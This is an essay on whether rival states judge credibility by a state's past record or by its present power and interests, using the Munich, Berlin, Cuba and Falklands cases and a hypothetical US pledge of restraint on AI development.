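# Do Rivals Judge a State by Its Record or by Its Present Interests? Credibility, American Treaty Exits and a Pledge of Restraint on AI

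## What are the two theories of credibility?

In international relations, credibility is an observer's estimate of how likely a state is to carry out its threats or promises. Scholars disagree about how observers make that estimate. Some think a government looks at its rival's record of keeping or breaking commitments. Others think it looks only at the rival's present power and what the rival has at stake now.

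Suppose the United States promises not to train AI systems beyond a certain level of capability as long as China does the same. Chinese leaders must decide whether to rely on the promise. If they hold back and the Americans do not, China falls behind in a technology with military uses. If they race ahead when the Americans meant what they said, both sides lose a bargain they wanted. One adviser in Beijing might recall that the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, and conclude that American promises are unreliable. Her colleague might reply that those exits are irrelevant, and that China should ask what the Americans would gain by cheating today. The first adviser reasons as past actions theory predicts, and her colleague reasons as current calculus theory predicts.

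Scholars in the field began using the word "credibility" after the Munich agreement of 1938, for what the leaders who appeased Hitler had lacked. It became a central worry for American policymakers in the Cold War, when the United States had promised to defend distant allies against a rival with nuclear weapons.

### The terms of the debate

A threat is a commitment to hurt another state if it does a certain thing. In October 1962, for example, President Kennedy announced that any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere would bring "a full retaliatory response" upon the Soviet Union. The economist Thomas Schelling discusses this threat in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). An assurance is a promise not to do something harmful, usually on condition that the other side complies. For example, a state might promise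 not to bring back sanctions while another state keeps its centrifuges below an agreed number. A pledge of restraint is an assurance by which a state limits its own development or use of a capability, as in the AI example.

Power here means the ability to carry out a commitment without losses greater than the state can bear. In 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling questioned Khrushchev's power to carry out the threat, remarking that he may not have had any missiles to launch at Washington at the time. Interests are what the state has at stake in the matter at hand, and they can differ even when the army is the same. Schelling wrote that nobody doubted federal troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that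 American troops would defend France.

Resolve is how far a state will risk war or accept losses to get what it wants. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, trace it to how much the state values what is at stake and how much it minds the losses of war. In their reading, Egypt showed resolve in 1973 by going to war with Israel although it was the weaker side. Reliability is how far a state keeps its promises once keeping them becomes burdensome. A state can have plenty of one and little of the other. For example, a government may be ready to fight for years over a border province but drop a trade agreement as soon as a domestic industry complains.

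Most of the research concerns resolve, and Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020), in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, fault the field for giving too little attention to other important types of reputation. This gap matters because Chinese leaders weighing an American pledge of restraint would care less about whether the United States would fight than about whether it would keep its word when doing so hurt its interests.

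A reputation is a belief that others hold about a lasting trait of a state or leader, based on past behaviour. It has nothing to do with being liked, as *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*, a column from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, points out. If Soviet leaders concluded from the American intervention in Korea that the United States would fight for distant partners, that conclusion was part of America's reputation. People often use "reputation" and "credibility" interchangeably, and the historian Robert McMahon, quoted in The Critic's *Why is the U.S. facing a "crisis of credibility"?* (2024), describes credibility as a "blend" of resolve, reliability and other qualities. Keeping the two terms distinct makes the theories easier to compare. Credibility here belongs to a particular threat or promise rather than to a state or leader, so others may believe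 one of a government's threats and disbelieve another made the same day.

### Past actions theory

According to past actions theory, observers judge a state's credibility by its record of keeping or breaking commitments. Rivals therefore doubt a government that has backed down from a threat or broken a promise. The classic source is Schelling's argument that a state's commitments are interdependent.

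Schelling argues that a state hardly needs to persuade anyone that it would defend its own territory. Convincing a rival that it would fight abroad is much harder, because war is terrible and the rival can see that the state would rather stay out of it. The state cannot just say that it would fight. It has to put itself in a position where it has to react, or where not reacting would do it too much harm. Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of Nationalist China, did this physically by moving a large part of his best troops to Quemoy, an exposed position from which they could hardly have withdrawn under fire.

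Most commitments involve no such trap, and a state that breaks one damages its reputation instead. Schelling wrote that the Americans in effect told the Soviets that the United States had to react in one place because otherwise "they would not believe us when we say that we will react there". He illustrated the point with an admitted fantasy in which the United States let the Soviets have California, then attacked them in full force when they reached for Texas. The Soviets could "sue for breach of promise", because the Americans had virtually told them that they could have Texas too. On this account, the United States deters an attack on Berlin by giving the city some of the status of California.

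In this argument, a state's record matters in two ways. Rivals use it as evidence about what the state will do next, and the state's wish to protect it makes its threats more believable. Because a retreat from Berlin would make American threats elsewhere less credible, the United States has a reason to fight for Berlin beyond the worth of the city. The Soviets know this, so they take the threat to defend it more seriously. The second effect depends on the first, because if rivals never looked at the record, a retreat from Berlin would not damage American credibility in Korea.

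Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo set out the reason later game theorists gave for judging a state by its record. A challenger does not know how reluctant a defender is to fight. When it makes a demand, very reluctant defenders give way and the others refuse. Suppose reluctance runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only defenders above 60 accept the demand. Before the dispute, an observer's best guess is 50. If the defender gives way, the observer knows that its reluctance is between 60 and 100, and the best guess rises to 80. If the defender refuses, the best guess falls to 30. After a retreat, challengers should therefore demand more than they otherwise would, and some who would have left the defender alone should now make demands.

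The theory has a strong and a weak form, which differ on how widely a broken commitment counts. In the strong form it counts everywhere. If a state backs down in a territorial dispute with one country in Asia, a different country will take that into account in a dispute with the same state over a regime in Europe. In the weak form only similar cases count, and they may be similar in the countries involved, the kind of issue or the leader in office. The arithmetic above supports the weak form. A best guess of 80 is useful in the next dispute only if the same hidden cost applies there, and a government that will not fight for a remote colony may fight very hard for its capital. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo observe that the strong form rests more on assumption than on argument, since nothing in deterrence theory implies that the lessons of an old dispute outweigh the particulars of a new one.

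Scholars usually associate the strong form with Schelling, though his chapter is more careful. He doubted that the United States could identify itself with Pakistan as it could with Great Britain, however many treaties it signed. He also thought that the damage from inaction depended on what others had expected. The Berlin Wall embarrassed the United States because people believed it had some obligation to stop the wall. The embarrassment would have been smaller if the United States had never made claims about East Berlin that seemed inconsistent with a wall.

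### Current calculus theory

Daryl Press, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, gave the standard account of the rival view, which holds that observers believe a commitment when it serves important interests of the state that makes it and that state has the power to carry it out. His doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?* (2001), called this the "power/interests hypothesis" and contrasted it with a "reputation hypothesis". His later book used the names "current calculus" and "past actions" instead.

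To be credible, a state must have both the power to carry out its threat and enough at stake to do so. Rivals will doubt a great naval power that threatens war over a fishing quota, because it has too little at stake. They will also doubt a small country that threatens to blockade a superpower, even if it has everything at stake, because it has no fleet. In *Red lines and red herrings* (2013), Jennifer Lind and Press reduce the assessment to whether the leader who makes the threat can carry it out and whether doing so would serve his interests.

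Current calculus theory holds that observers judge a state's power and interests from the present situation, including the balance of forces, geography and trade, and not from its history of kept and broken promises. That history can also be a clue to interests, since a state that once fought for an island presumably values it. Press granted, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo note, that if decision makers use a rival's history of keeping commitments to work out its interests or power, reputation matters after all. Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, writes about how leaders assess credibility during crises, after a threat has been made, so the theory need not cover the quiet years in which a rival decides whether to start a crisis.

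Current calculus theory is attractive because a state that bluffed over something trivial may be serious about something vital, and a rival who relied on the old bluff could blunder into a war. The theories also differ on what changes a state's credibility and how quickly. If current calculus theory is right, a state's credibility can change within months because it has built up its forces or found a new interest in a region, even if it has neither kept nor broken a commitment. Under past actions theory, credibility changes when the state keeps or breaks its commitments, and a new army does little by itself to repair a bad reputation.

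The two theories make the same prediction when a state has a good record and strong interests, or a bad record and weak ones, so these cases cannot help decide between them. The table covers the other two cases, a good record with weak interests and a bad record with strong ones. In both, the state has enough power to carry out its threat.

| The state that makes the threat | Past actions theory, strong form | Past actions theory, weak form | Current calculus theory |
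|---|---|---|---|
| Bad record, strong present interests | Rivals doubt the threat | Rivals doubt it if the state backed down in similar cases | Rivals believe the threat |
| Good record, weak present interests | Rivals believe the threat | Rivals believe it if the state stood firm in similar cases | Rivals doubt the threat |

In a passage of *Calculating Credibility* quoted by the blog Duck of Minerva, Press writes that threats backed by power and interest "will be believed even if the country has bluffed in the past". His theory, like most of this literature, came from studying threats of force, so applying it to promises of restraint needs a separate argument.

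### Whether to fight, or stay bound, for the sake of a name

The two theories have different implications for when a state should go to war. Let V be the value of the thing in dispute, C what the state would lose by fighting for it, and R what the state would gain later because rivals continue to believe it. Fighting is worth it if V + R is greater than C. In the strong form of past actions theory, R includes gains across all the state's commitments, so it can justify a war over a place of almost no value. In the weak form, R includes only gains from commitments that resemble this one. In current calculus theory, R is zero, so the state should fight only if V is greater than C.

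American leaders have often reasoned as though R were large. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo recount that President Truman justified the intervention in Korea by arguing that inaction "would be an open invitation to new acts of aggression elsewhere". In a March 1965 memorandum, later published with the Pentagon Papers, the senior Defense Department official John McNaughton assigned 70 percent of the weight among American aims in Vietnam to avoiding a humiliating defeat that would damage the country's reputation as a guarantor. In 1975, after the loss of Vietnam, the Ford administration responded aggressively when Cambodia seized an American container ship, the *Mayaguez*, to show that the country was still willing to fight.

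If current calculus theory is right, that part of the reasoning was a mistake, and it contributed to very large wars in Korea and Vietnam. Press concluded in his thesis that countries should not fight to build a reputation for credibility. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), he added that Washington's fear of backing down had made its foreign policy needlessly rigid. Jonathan Mercer had already argued in *Reputation and International Politics* that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for, which almost directly contradicts Schelling's remark that face is "one of the few things worth fighting over". If past actions theory is right, however, a government that follows this advice avoids one war but invites several challenges.

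The argument resumed over Syria. President Obama had said that he would attack if the Syrian government used chemical weapons. When evidence emerged that it had, he referred the question to Congress, which declined to act. Zakaria, in *Trump's red lines mean nothing now* (2026), recalls that Donald Trump called the episode a disaster and that Marco Rubio, then a senator, spoke of "generational and reputational damage". While the debate was still going on, Lind and Press had rejected the premise that inaction would damage American credibility elsewhere. They argued that Kim Jong Un would look to an alliance of more than six decades and Washington's growing concern with East Asia to judge whether the United States would defend South Korea, and would learn next to nothing from American reluctance to stop a humanitarian disaster in Syria.

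While a leader is convinced that his country's reputation is at stake, he has one more reason to stand firm. A rival could count that conviction among the leader's present interests and believe his threat without considering what the country did in the past. A mistaken belief in past actions theory might therefore lend some credibility to threats that would otherwise have had little.

The same reasoning applies to treaties. A government may decide that an arms control agreement now does it more harm than good, apart from any effect on its reputation. On past actions theory, it may still do well to remain, because leaving would make rivals less willing to trust its next signature. On current calculus theory, it would lose only the benefits of the treaty itself, because rivals will judge its next promise by whether keeping that promise would suit it at the time.

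## What is the evidence that leaders look at present power and interests?

The best-known evidence for current calculus theory comes from three confrontations: the crises of 1938 and 1939 between Germany and the Western Allies, the dispute over Berlin from 1958 to 1961, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Press studied Berlin and Cuba in his thesis and later added the German case in *The Credibility of Power* and *Calculating Credibility*. In the 1990s, Ted Hopf and Jonathan Mercer had already found little sign that governments judge a rival by its retreats. Hopf studied Soviet views of American defeats in the Third World, and Mercer studied European crises before the First World War.

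### Press's method

Press chose crises in which the adversary's record and its power implied different levels of credibility. He worked out how credible the adversary's threats in each crisis should have looked under each theory. He then read what leaders and their advisers had said to one another about the adversary, using American and British archives for Berlin and Cuba.

He wanted to know whether officials expected the adversary to act, whether they became more or less sure of it over time, and what reasons they gave. A British minister might expect the Soviets to close the roads to Berlin because Soviet divisions surround the city, or because Khrushchev usually does what he says. Both reasons lead to the same forecast, but only the second would support past actions theory.

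Private discussions are better evidence of how leaders judge threats than speeches are. A leader who takes a threat seriously may call it a bluff in public to steady his allies or discourage the other side. He has less reason to mislead the advisers helping him decide what to do.

### Germany and the Western Allies, 1938–39

If leaders ever judge an adversary by its record, German leaders should have judged Britain and France by theirs in the years of appeasement. By the summer of 1938 that record was poor. Britain and France had protested but not fought when Germany announced in 1935 that it was rearming beyond the Versailles treaty's limits, sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, and annexed Austria in March 1938. At Munich that September they agreed to hand Germany the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia. The following March, Germany occupied the rest of the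 Czech lands, and Britain promised to support Poland.

The balance of forces in 1938 favoured Germany much less than this run of successes suggests. General Franz Halder, who became chief of the German General Staff that year, told Allied interrogators after the war that Germany had had only 21 divisions, two of them armoured, against 45 well-trained Czech divisions behind fortifications. Halder had a motive to stress German weakness, since he also claimed, as Time reported, that senior officers had been preparing to arrest Hitler when Chamberlain flew out to placate him. But other evidence also suggests that Germany was weak. An International Churchill Society article describes a German navy capable of only a few desperate raids on British trade and an economy short of nearly every raw material except coal. Richard Langworth reports that the historian Williamson Murray, using German and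 British archives, found an enormous shift in Germany's favour after Munich.

Past actions theory predicts that German leaders doubted Allied threats in 1938 and doubted them even more in 1939, after Munich had damaged the Allied record. Current calculus theory predicts that they believed the threats in 1938, when the Allies were stronger, and dismissed them in 1939, after the balance of power had moved towards Germany. Both theories therefore predict that Allied credibility fell between the two years, so the real test is how German leaders saw the Allies in 1938, after three years of retreats but before the balance had shifted.

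Press argues that German leaders believed British and French threats while the balance of power favoured the Allies, and stopped once it favoured Germany. General Ludwig Beck, Halder's predecessor, fits this account. He had watched the Allies give way over the Rhineland and Austria, yet he warned in 1938 that attacking Czechoslovakia would bring Britain and France into a war that Germany would lose. He resigned that August after failing to change Hitler's mind.

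Hitler had seen the same retreats and thought the Allies would stay out. According to his adjutant Friedrich Hossbach's notes of a November 1937 meeting, Hitler told his commanders that Britain had almost certainly written off Czechoslovakia already. He cited Britain's difficulties in the Empire and its reluctance to enter another long European war. These arguments concern British interests, so they fit current calculus theory as well as Beck's do, although the two men reached opposite conclusions. We can use the theory to explain what German leaders argued about, but not to predict which of them would prevail.

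According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's *Revisiting Reputation*, Press found no evidence that Nazi leaders made predictions from their opponents' record of backing down. One of Hitler's speeches is harder to reconcile with that reading. On 22 August 1939, ten days before the invasion of Poland, Hitler addressed his senior commanders. In the version reproduced by the Mosse Program (2023) at the University of Wisconsin, he recalled "those poor worms Daladier and Chamberlain in Munich" and predicted that they would be "too cowardly to attack", judging the Allies by a past retreat.

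The speech is inconclusive evidence because no verbatim transcript survives and the versions differ. In the same version, Hitler said that he would not have ordered the attack if his army had needed even a year to defeat Poland, since Germany could not fight a long war. Another version contains a similar insult, but among remarks about Britain's unfinished naval programme and the handful of divisions it could send to the Continent. Hitler was trying to reassure his commanders, and he evidently thought that a reminder of Munich would help. I would count the speech as an exception to Press's finding for that reason, although a defender of Press could say that Hitler was only embellishing an argument about power. A single exception does not overturn the finding.

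It is also difficult to establish how the balance of power looked at the time. In *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue that British leaders thought the balance had already shifted towards Germany by the Rhineland crisis of 1936, and hoped that rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade. This is almost the opposite of what Murray found. Press's claim concerns German beliefs, so British pessimism does not refute it. But it does show that historians cannot work out what current calculus theory predicts by counting divisions afterwards. They have to learn how strong the Allies looked to German leaders, often from the same documents that show whether those leaders believed Allied threats. In those documents, a general who feared Britain for some other reason might well have described it as strong.

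The profession of the people who wrote the documents may matter too. Casler (2021) used text analysis of two collections of American national security papers, along with two early Cold War cases, and found that military officials tend to equate credibility with capabilities, while diplomats equate it with reputation. If German officials differed in the same way, a study that relied heavily on generals' papers would contain a lot about divisions and aircraft and little about broken promises. Casler's evidence is American, so this is only a reason for caution about the German case.

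### Soviet threats over Berlin, 1958–61

Berlin is a clearer test, because the Soviet record got worse while Soviet power grew. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and the American, British and French garrisons there depended on routes that Soviet forces could close. George and Smoke (1974) note in *Deterrence in American foreign policy* that the city went almost ten years without a major crisis after the Soviets lifted their blockade in 1949.

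In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept that West Berlin would become a demilitarised "free city". If they refused, he would sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany and give it control of the access routes. The deadline passed in May 1959 and he did not carry out the threat. At Vienna in June 1961 he gave President Kennedy a new deadline, the end of that year. The East Germans began to build the Berlin Wall in August, and in October Khrushchev dropped the deadline without having given East Germany control over Western access.

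The Soviets had far more troops around Berlin than the Western powers. NATO relied on the threat that fighting there might become a nuclear war, in which the United States had a large advantage. But the Soviets were building more missiles and bombers during these years that could reach Western Europe and the United States, so the American threat became more dangerous to carry out.

Press found that Soviet credibility rose between 1958 and 1962 as Soviet forces grew, despite years of unfulfilled threats. This is what we would expect if Western officials judged the Soviets by their power and interests. If they had judged them by their record, they would have taken each new ultimatum less seriously than the last. Press also found that American and British officials worried constantly about their own countries' reputations but did not use past Soviet behaviour to judge whether the Soviets would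 act.

These officials thought about reputation all the time and feared that Moscow would draw lessons from any Western retreat. They had every reason to draw the same sort of lesson from Soviet retreats, but in Press's reading they did not. That is hard to explain as simple inattention to reputation.

The case has two difficulties. First, the Soviet record may not have been as bad as the test requires. When the 1959 deadline expired, the foreign ministers of the four powers were already negotiating in Geneva. *Britain and the Soviet Union*, a London School of Economics thesis on the talks between November 1958 and May 1960, gives the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and Khrushchev crucial roles in the search for an interim agreement. An official in London could reasonably have concluded that Khrushchev had used his ultimatum to get talks and postponed it because he had got them.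 On that view, the lapsed deadline was not much of a retreat, and past actions theory would not predict a large loss of credibility.

The other difficulty is that Soviet power did not appear to grow steadily. In September 1961, after studying new satellite photographs, American intelligence sharply reduced its estimate of the number of Soviet missiles that could reach the United States. If officials were following the nuclear balance closely, Soviet threats should have looked somewhat weaker that autumn than in the summer. Press's result does not depend on missile numbers alone, since the Soviets could still devastate Western Europe and had Berlin surrounded. Soviet interests may also have grown, because the flight of East Germans through Berlin seriously threatened the East German state. But a scholar who can choose among several kinds of power and interest could explain almost any change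 in credibility afterwards.

Press studied Western assessments of the Soviets, while Danielle Lupton's chapter *A Reputation for Resolute Action* examines Khrushchev's view of President Eisenhower in the years before the 1958 ultimatum. She finds that Eisenhower's early statements strongly influenced his reputation because they led Khrushchev to expect certain behaviour from him. So even if Press is right about officials in Washington and London, Khrushchev may have judged his adversary partly by its past actions.

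### The Cuban missile crisis, 1962

By October 1962 the Soviet record of carrying out threats was even worse, because Khrushchev had let two Berlin deadlines lapse. In September the Soviet government had warned that an attack on Cuba would not go unpunished. When American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites on the island the next month, Kennedy and his advisers had to judge what the Soviets would do if the United States bombed the sites, invaded or stopped Soviet ships.

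The United States had many more nuclear weapons that could reach the Soviet Union than the Soviets had that could reach the United States, and it could easily put more ships, aircraft and troops into the Caribbean. But the Soviets could destroy at least some American cities and much of Western Europe, and they had the stronger army around Berlin. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021), which traces who proposed which policy in the American deliberations, draws on the view in earlier studies that nuclear retaliation is infeasible in most cases, partly because the opponent can strike back. If so, Kennedy's large lead in warheads was less useful than it looked.

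Past actions theory predicts that the Americans would have discounted the danger of a Soviet response, because the Soviets had repeatedly backed down. Current calculus theory predicts that they would have feared a response wherever the Soviets had the means and a strong reason to act, especially in Berlin. Press concludes that the Americans again judged the Soviets by their power and interests.

On 19 October, in a meeting he secretly recorded, Kennedy told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the Soviets, after all their statements, could not let the United States destroy the missiles and kill many Russians without responding, and that if they did not act in Cuba they would act in Berlin. Khrushchev's lapsed ultimatums did not reassure him. But he expected Khrushchev to feel bound by his own public words, so the interests he attributed to the Soviets included concern for their reputation.

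American caution alone is weak evidence of how likely the Americans thought a Soviet response was. Suppose an adviser starts with a 40 percent chance that the Soviets will retaliate and cuts it to 20 percent because Khrushchev backed down over Berlin. If retaliation could lead to nuclear war, 20 percent is still frightening, so the record may change his estimate without changing his advice. Press's evidence about the reasons officials gave is therefore more useful here than their caution.

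The Soviets had also broken an assurance to Washington that they would put no offensive weapons in Cuba. Press asked whether the Americans believed Soviet threats, and his answer does not show whether they would have relied on another such assurance.

### Objections to the choice of cases

Press chose serious crises between great powers, in which leaders had a great deal of fresh intelligence about the other side. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo object in *Revisiting Reputation* that an adversary's record may have shaped a leader's view of its interests before the crisis starts. If so, the leader has no need to mention the record.

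There are also few independent tests. Berlin and Cuba involve the same Soviet leader and many of the same American officials, who saw the two disputes as parts of a single contest. If Kennedy's circle had an unusual way of thinking about Khrushchev, it would affect both cases.

Harvey and Mitton, in *Fighting for Credibility*, look instead at American confrontations with much weaker opponents, from the Gulf War of 1991 to the dispute over Syria's chemical weapons in 2013. In these conflicts nobody could doubt American power, and the opponent mostly had to guess whether the United States cared enough to use it. The American record might therefore have been more informative for Saddam Hussein or Bashar al-Assad than the Soviet record was for Kennedy. Harvey and Mitton argue, against the critics, that credibility is important. If they are right, Press's findings could be correct for his own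 cases but a poor guide to confrontations where only the stronger state's interest is in doubt.

A reader also has to trust that the documents Press cites are typical of the ones he read, and that those are typical of what officials said. *Archives and Inference*, a study of how political scientists use historical documents, makes this complaint about the whole field. Officials decide what to write down, archives decide what to keep and release, and scholars decide what to read and quote. When scholars do not explain how they made their selection, readers have difficulty judging what the sources show. This is a particular problem for Press because part of his finding is that officials did not mention the Soviet record, which no number of quotations can prove.

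### Soviet lessons from American defeats

Hopf's *Peripheral Visions* (1994) tests the fear that American leaders expressed most often in the Cold War, that a defeat in a remote country would encourage the Soviets to challenge the United States somewhere important. Hopf examined speeches and articles by Soviet leaders and foreign policy specialists between 1965 and 1990 to see what they had learned from American conduct in the Third World. During that period, the United States lost in Vietnam and a Soviet-backed movement won in Angola. If Schelling's interdependence argument held in its strong form, Soviet observers should have concluded from these events that American commitments in Europe and East Asia had weakened.

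According to *Revisiting Reputation*, Hopf found that Soviet leaders inferred nothing about likely American behaviour in Europe or East Asia from American actions in peripheral regions. Current calculus theory can easily explain this, because West Germany and Japan mattered much more to the United States than Angola did, and they mattered just as much after the Americans lost in Angola.

Unlike Press, Hopf relied largely on public statements. Soviet leaders had to fit these to official doctrine, and might have praised American strength or mocked American weakness for reasons of their own. They could also have privately concluded that the United States had lost its resolve, and acted on that conclusion without mentioning it in a speech. Hopf covered a long period and many events, so a single misleading statement is less likely to have produced his result, but he could not see most of what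 Soviet leaders said to each other.

His finding also counts only against the broadest version of past actions theory. The political scientist Paul Huth, assessing the research on reputation in 1997, thought a state's past behaviour was most likely to matter in disputes with the same adversary or in the same region. Even if Soviet leaders drew no conclusions about Berlin from Angola, they might have drawn some about Mozambique. Mitton's *Selling Schelling Short* questions whether the critics of reputation have described Schelling's position accurately. If they have attacked a cruder theory than his, evidence like Hopf's weakens his position less than it appears to.

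### Mercer's theory of attribution

In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Mercer used social psychology to explain why a state that backs down might not get a reputation for weakness. Psychologists call the way people explain behaviour "attribution". Someone who sees a driver run a red light can attribute it to the driver's character (he is reckless) or to his situation (he is rushing to a hospital). Only the explanation by character gives much reason to expect him to run the next red light.

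Mercer argues that observers explain another state's behaviour by its character when they dislike the behaviour, and by its circumstances when they welcome it. Since a reputation is a belief about a lasting trait, only disliked behaviour can create one. This gives different results for adversaries and allies.

| What the other state does | How the observer regards it | How the observer explains it | Reputation that can form |
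|---|---|---|---|
| An adversary stands firm | Unwelcome | Character | Resolute |
| An adversary backs down | Welcome | Circumstances | None |
| An ally stands firm | Welcome | Circumstances | None |
| An ally backs down | Unwelcome | Character | Irresolute |

Mercer tested his theory against deterrence theory in a series of crises before the First World War, including the First Moroccan Crisis of 1905–06 and the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09. The theories make different predictions about the Bosnian crisis, in which Russia objected to Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia-Herzegovina but gave way under German pressure in March 1909. Deterrence theory predicts that Germany and Austria-Hungary would conclude that Russia lacked resolve. Mercer's theory predicts that they would welcome the retreat and explain it by Russia's situation, such as its exhaustion after losing a war to Japan, so they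 would have no reason to expect Russia to retreat again once it recovered.

Mercer therefore advises states not to fight for a reputation, since an adversary will not think a state weak because it once backed down, and an ally will not think it resolute because it once stood firm. The column from NIDS, the Japanese defence institute, attributes to him the stronger view that a state cannot acquire a favourable reputation for resolve at all. But as the table shows, an adversary that dislikes a state's firmness can come to regard the state as resolute. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore take Mercer's theory to imply that states which have shown resolve will face fewer challenges, a prediction that other critics of reputation reject.

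Mercer's theory is about resolve, but it implies that breaking a promise to a rival would hurt a state's reputation more than retreating would, because the rival would dislike the broken promise and so blame it on the state's character.

*Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation* challenges Mercer's claim that a state cannot gain a reputation for weakness by doing what its adversaries want. It examines how militant Islamists have perceived American and Soviet interventions in the Muslim world since the 1980s. Osama bin Laden, for example, welcomed the American withdrawals from Lebanon and Somalia, but in his 1996 declaration of war on the United States he treated both as proof of cowardice. The article also finds that such observers do not credit their enemy with resolve even when it stands firm. It therefore rejects part of Mercer's account of observers' biases but agrees with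 his warning against fighting wars for reputation.

Hitler's remark about the "poor worms" of Munich raises the same difficulty. He had won the Sudetenland without fighting, so Mercer's theory predicts that he would attribute the Allied concession to circumstances. Instead he attributed it to the character of two men. Mercer could reply that Hitler had wanted a war in 1938 and resented the settlement, which would make the concession unwelcome. There is some evidence for that, but the reply makes the theory hard to test, because a historian has to discover what an observer really wanted before saying which explanation the theory predicts.

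I also doubt that the distinction between character and circumstances matters as much as Mercer's argument requires. If Germany thought that Russia gave way in 1909 because its army was weak, Germany had reason to expect another retreat for as long as the army stayed weak. The Germans would then have learned something useful about the next few years without drawing any conclusion about Russian character. This is consistent with current calculus theory, but it means that a rival can learn from a past retreat even when the retreat does not create a reputation.

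### Two further arguments for interests over reputation

Vesna Danilovic used statistics to study extended deterrence, in which a state tries to protect another country by threatening potential attackers. According to *Revisiting Reputation*, she found that what the defending state had at stake predicted success better than its reputation did. This supports Press's emphasis on interests, and it avoids some of the problems with his archival evidence because it doesn't depend on what leaders wrote down. But reputation could still matter, though less than interests.

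Shiping Tang argued more radically that reputations for resolve cannot form at all, because states live under anarchy. No authority above them enforces agreements or protects them from attack, so a state that wrongly assumes an adversary will back down may suffer a disaster with no one to rescue it. Tang concluded that states must prepare for the worst, treating an adversary as resolute even if it retreated last time and doubting an ally even if it fought last time.

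The weakness of this argument is that it would also apply to other kinds of reputation. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite studies that find reputation affects alliances, government debt and economic sanctions, and others that find states acquire reputations for honesty. States borrow money and choose allies under the same anarchy in which they threaten one another, so if a lender can learn from a government's past defaults, Tang needs to explain why a rival cannot learn from its past retreats.

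## How could a record matter if leaders never mention it?

Press found that officials in a crisis rarely used an adversary's record to predict what it would do. In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that the record may have influenced them anyway. They argue that governments use a rival's past behaviour to estimate its interests, mostly before a crisis starts. Once it starts, officials discuss newer information and may not mention the record, even though it has shaped what they think.

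### Estimating interests from past behaviour

A government cannot directly observe how much a rival cares about an island or how many deaths it would accept to keep it. It has to infer this from geography, trade, alliances, speeches and what the rival did in similar disputes. If the rival gave way in an earlier dispute, it probably placed a low value on the territory or was especially averse to war. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo point out that past actions work this way in game theorists' models of reputation.

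A state's record can shape an official's estimate of its interests, and she can later cite that estimate without mentioning the record. For example, she may watch a rival leave one colony and conclude that it has little at stake in another. Years later, she may tell her colleagues only the conclusion. A scholar who sorts officials' reasons into "record" and "interests" would count her remark as "interests".

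Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016), in *What American Credibility Myth?*, give the example of Saddam Hussein, who stood firm in 2003 partly because he doubted that the United States had the resolve to overthrow him. Over two decades, he had come to believe that the American public would tolerate few deaths. He recalled that the Americans had left Lebanon after some of their marines were killed there in 1983. His belief grew stronger when they chose not to advance on Baghdad in 1991, withdrew from Somalia and were reluctant to risk casualties over Kosovo. An adviser in 2003 could have summarised that belief as a judgement about present interests, without mentioning any of these events.

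Harvey and Mitton make the same argument from their study of American confrontations with weaker states. They criticise scholars who dismiss reputation for not asking how adversaries learn about American interests and power. In their account, lessons from Bosnia between 1992 and 1995 influenced behaviour in the 1999 Kosovo conflict. They call Press's division between past actions and current calculus "forced", and say that no prominent deterrence theorist has treated past behaviour as the only source of credibility. They agree with Press that power and interests matter, and that fighting solely for a reputation for resolve is foolish.

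How much a record adds depends on what else the observer knows. Observers could tell that the United States would defend California without studying American history. It was much harder to tell from geography whether Britain would fight for a few remote islands, so its behaviour in other colonies was more useful evidence.

### What leaders discuss once a crisis has begun

Officials have a rival's record before a crisis begins, but they learn about its troop movements and its replies to proposals during the crisis. When they meet every day, they naturally discuss what has changed since the last meeting. According to *Revisiting Reputation*, they have by then combined the record with everything else they know into a general view of the rival's interests. Press could therefore have found few references to the record whether or not it had influenced the officials.

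If this is right, a record's effect should be easiest to see in general deterrence, which means discouraging challenges before a crisis begins. A government considering a challenge cannot yet study the target's response, and it may not want to reveal its plans by asking questions or moving troops. It therefore has to rely more on what the target did in the past.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo illustrate this with the Falkland Islands. Argentina had spent decades trying to recover the islands, which it regarded as an illegitimate British colony, but Britain would not force the islanders to accept a transfer. In April 1982 Argentina's military junta invaded, confident that Britain would not respond with force. The Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that Britain had consistently made deals instead of fighting since the Suez crisis of 1956. His most recent example was Rhodesia,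 now Zimbabwe, where in his view Britain had abandoned 600,000 of its subjects.

After the invasion, Argentine representatives often repeated that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight for them, but they no longer discussed what Britain had done elsewhere. A historian who read only the papers from the weeks before the British fleet arrived would find this belief about British interests, but no direct sign that Britain's record had contributed to it.

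The belief was wrong. Costa Méndez had put the Falklands in the same class as Rhodesia, but Argentina then learned, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo note, that Britain did not regard the islands as a colony and would not bargain over them as it had over other territories. Britain retook the islands in June. A record can therefore influence a rival's decision even when it is a poor guide to what the state will do.

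Other explanations of the invasion are compatible with this one. Most scholars agree that the junta also wanted to distract Argentines from troubles at home, though Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think it would probably not have invaded if it had judged British resolve correctly. The junta also had current signs of British indifference, such as the British government's 1981 announcement that it would withdraw HMS *Endurance*, its patrol ship in the area. A defender of Press could argue that the junta would have drawn the same conclusion from that announcement alone. The case shows how a record can influence a decision and then drop out of the discussion, but it does not show how much the record influenced this one.

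### Which disputes become crises

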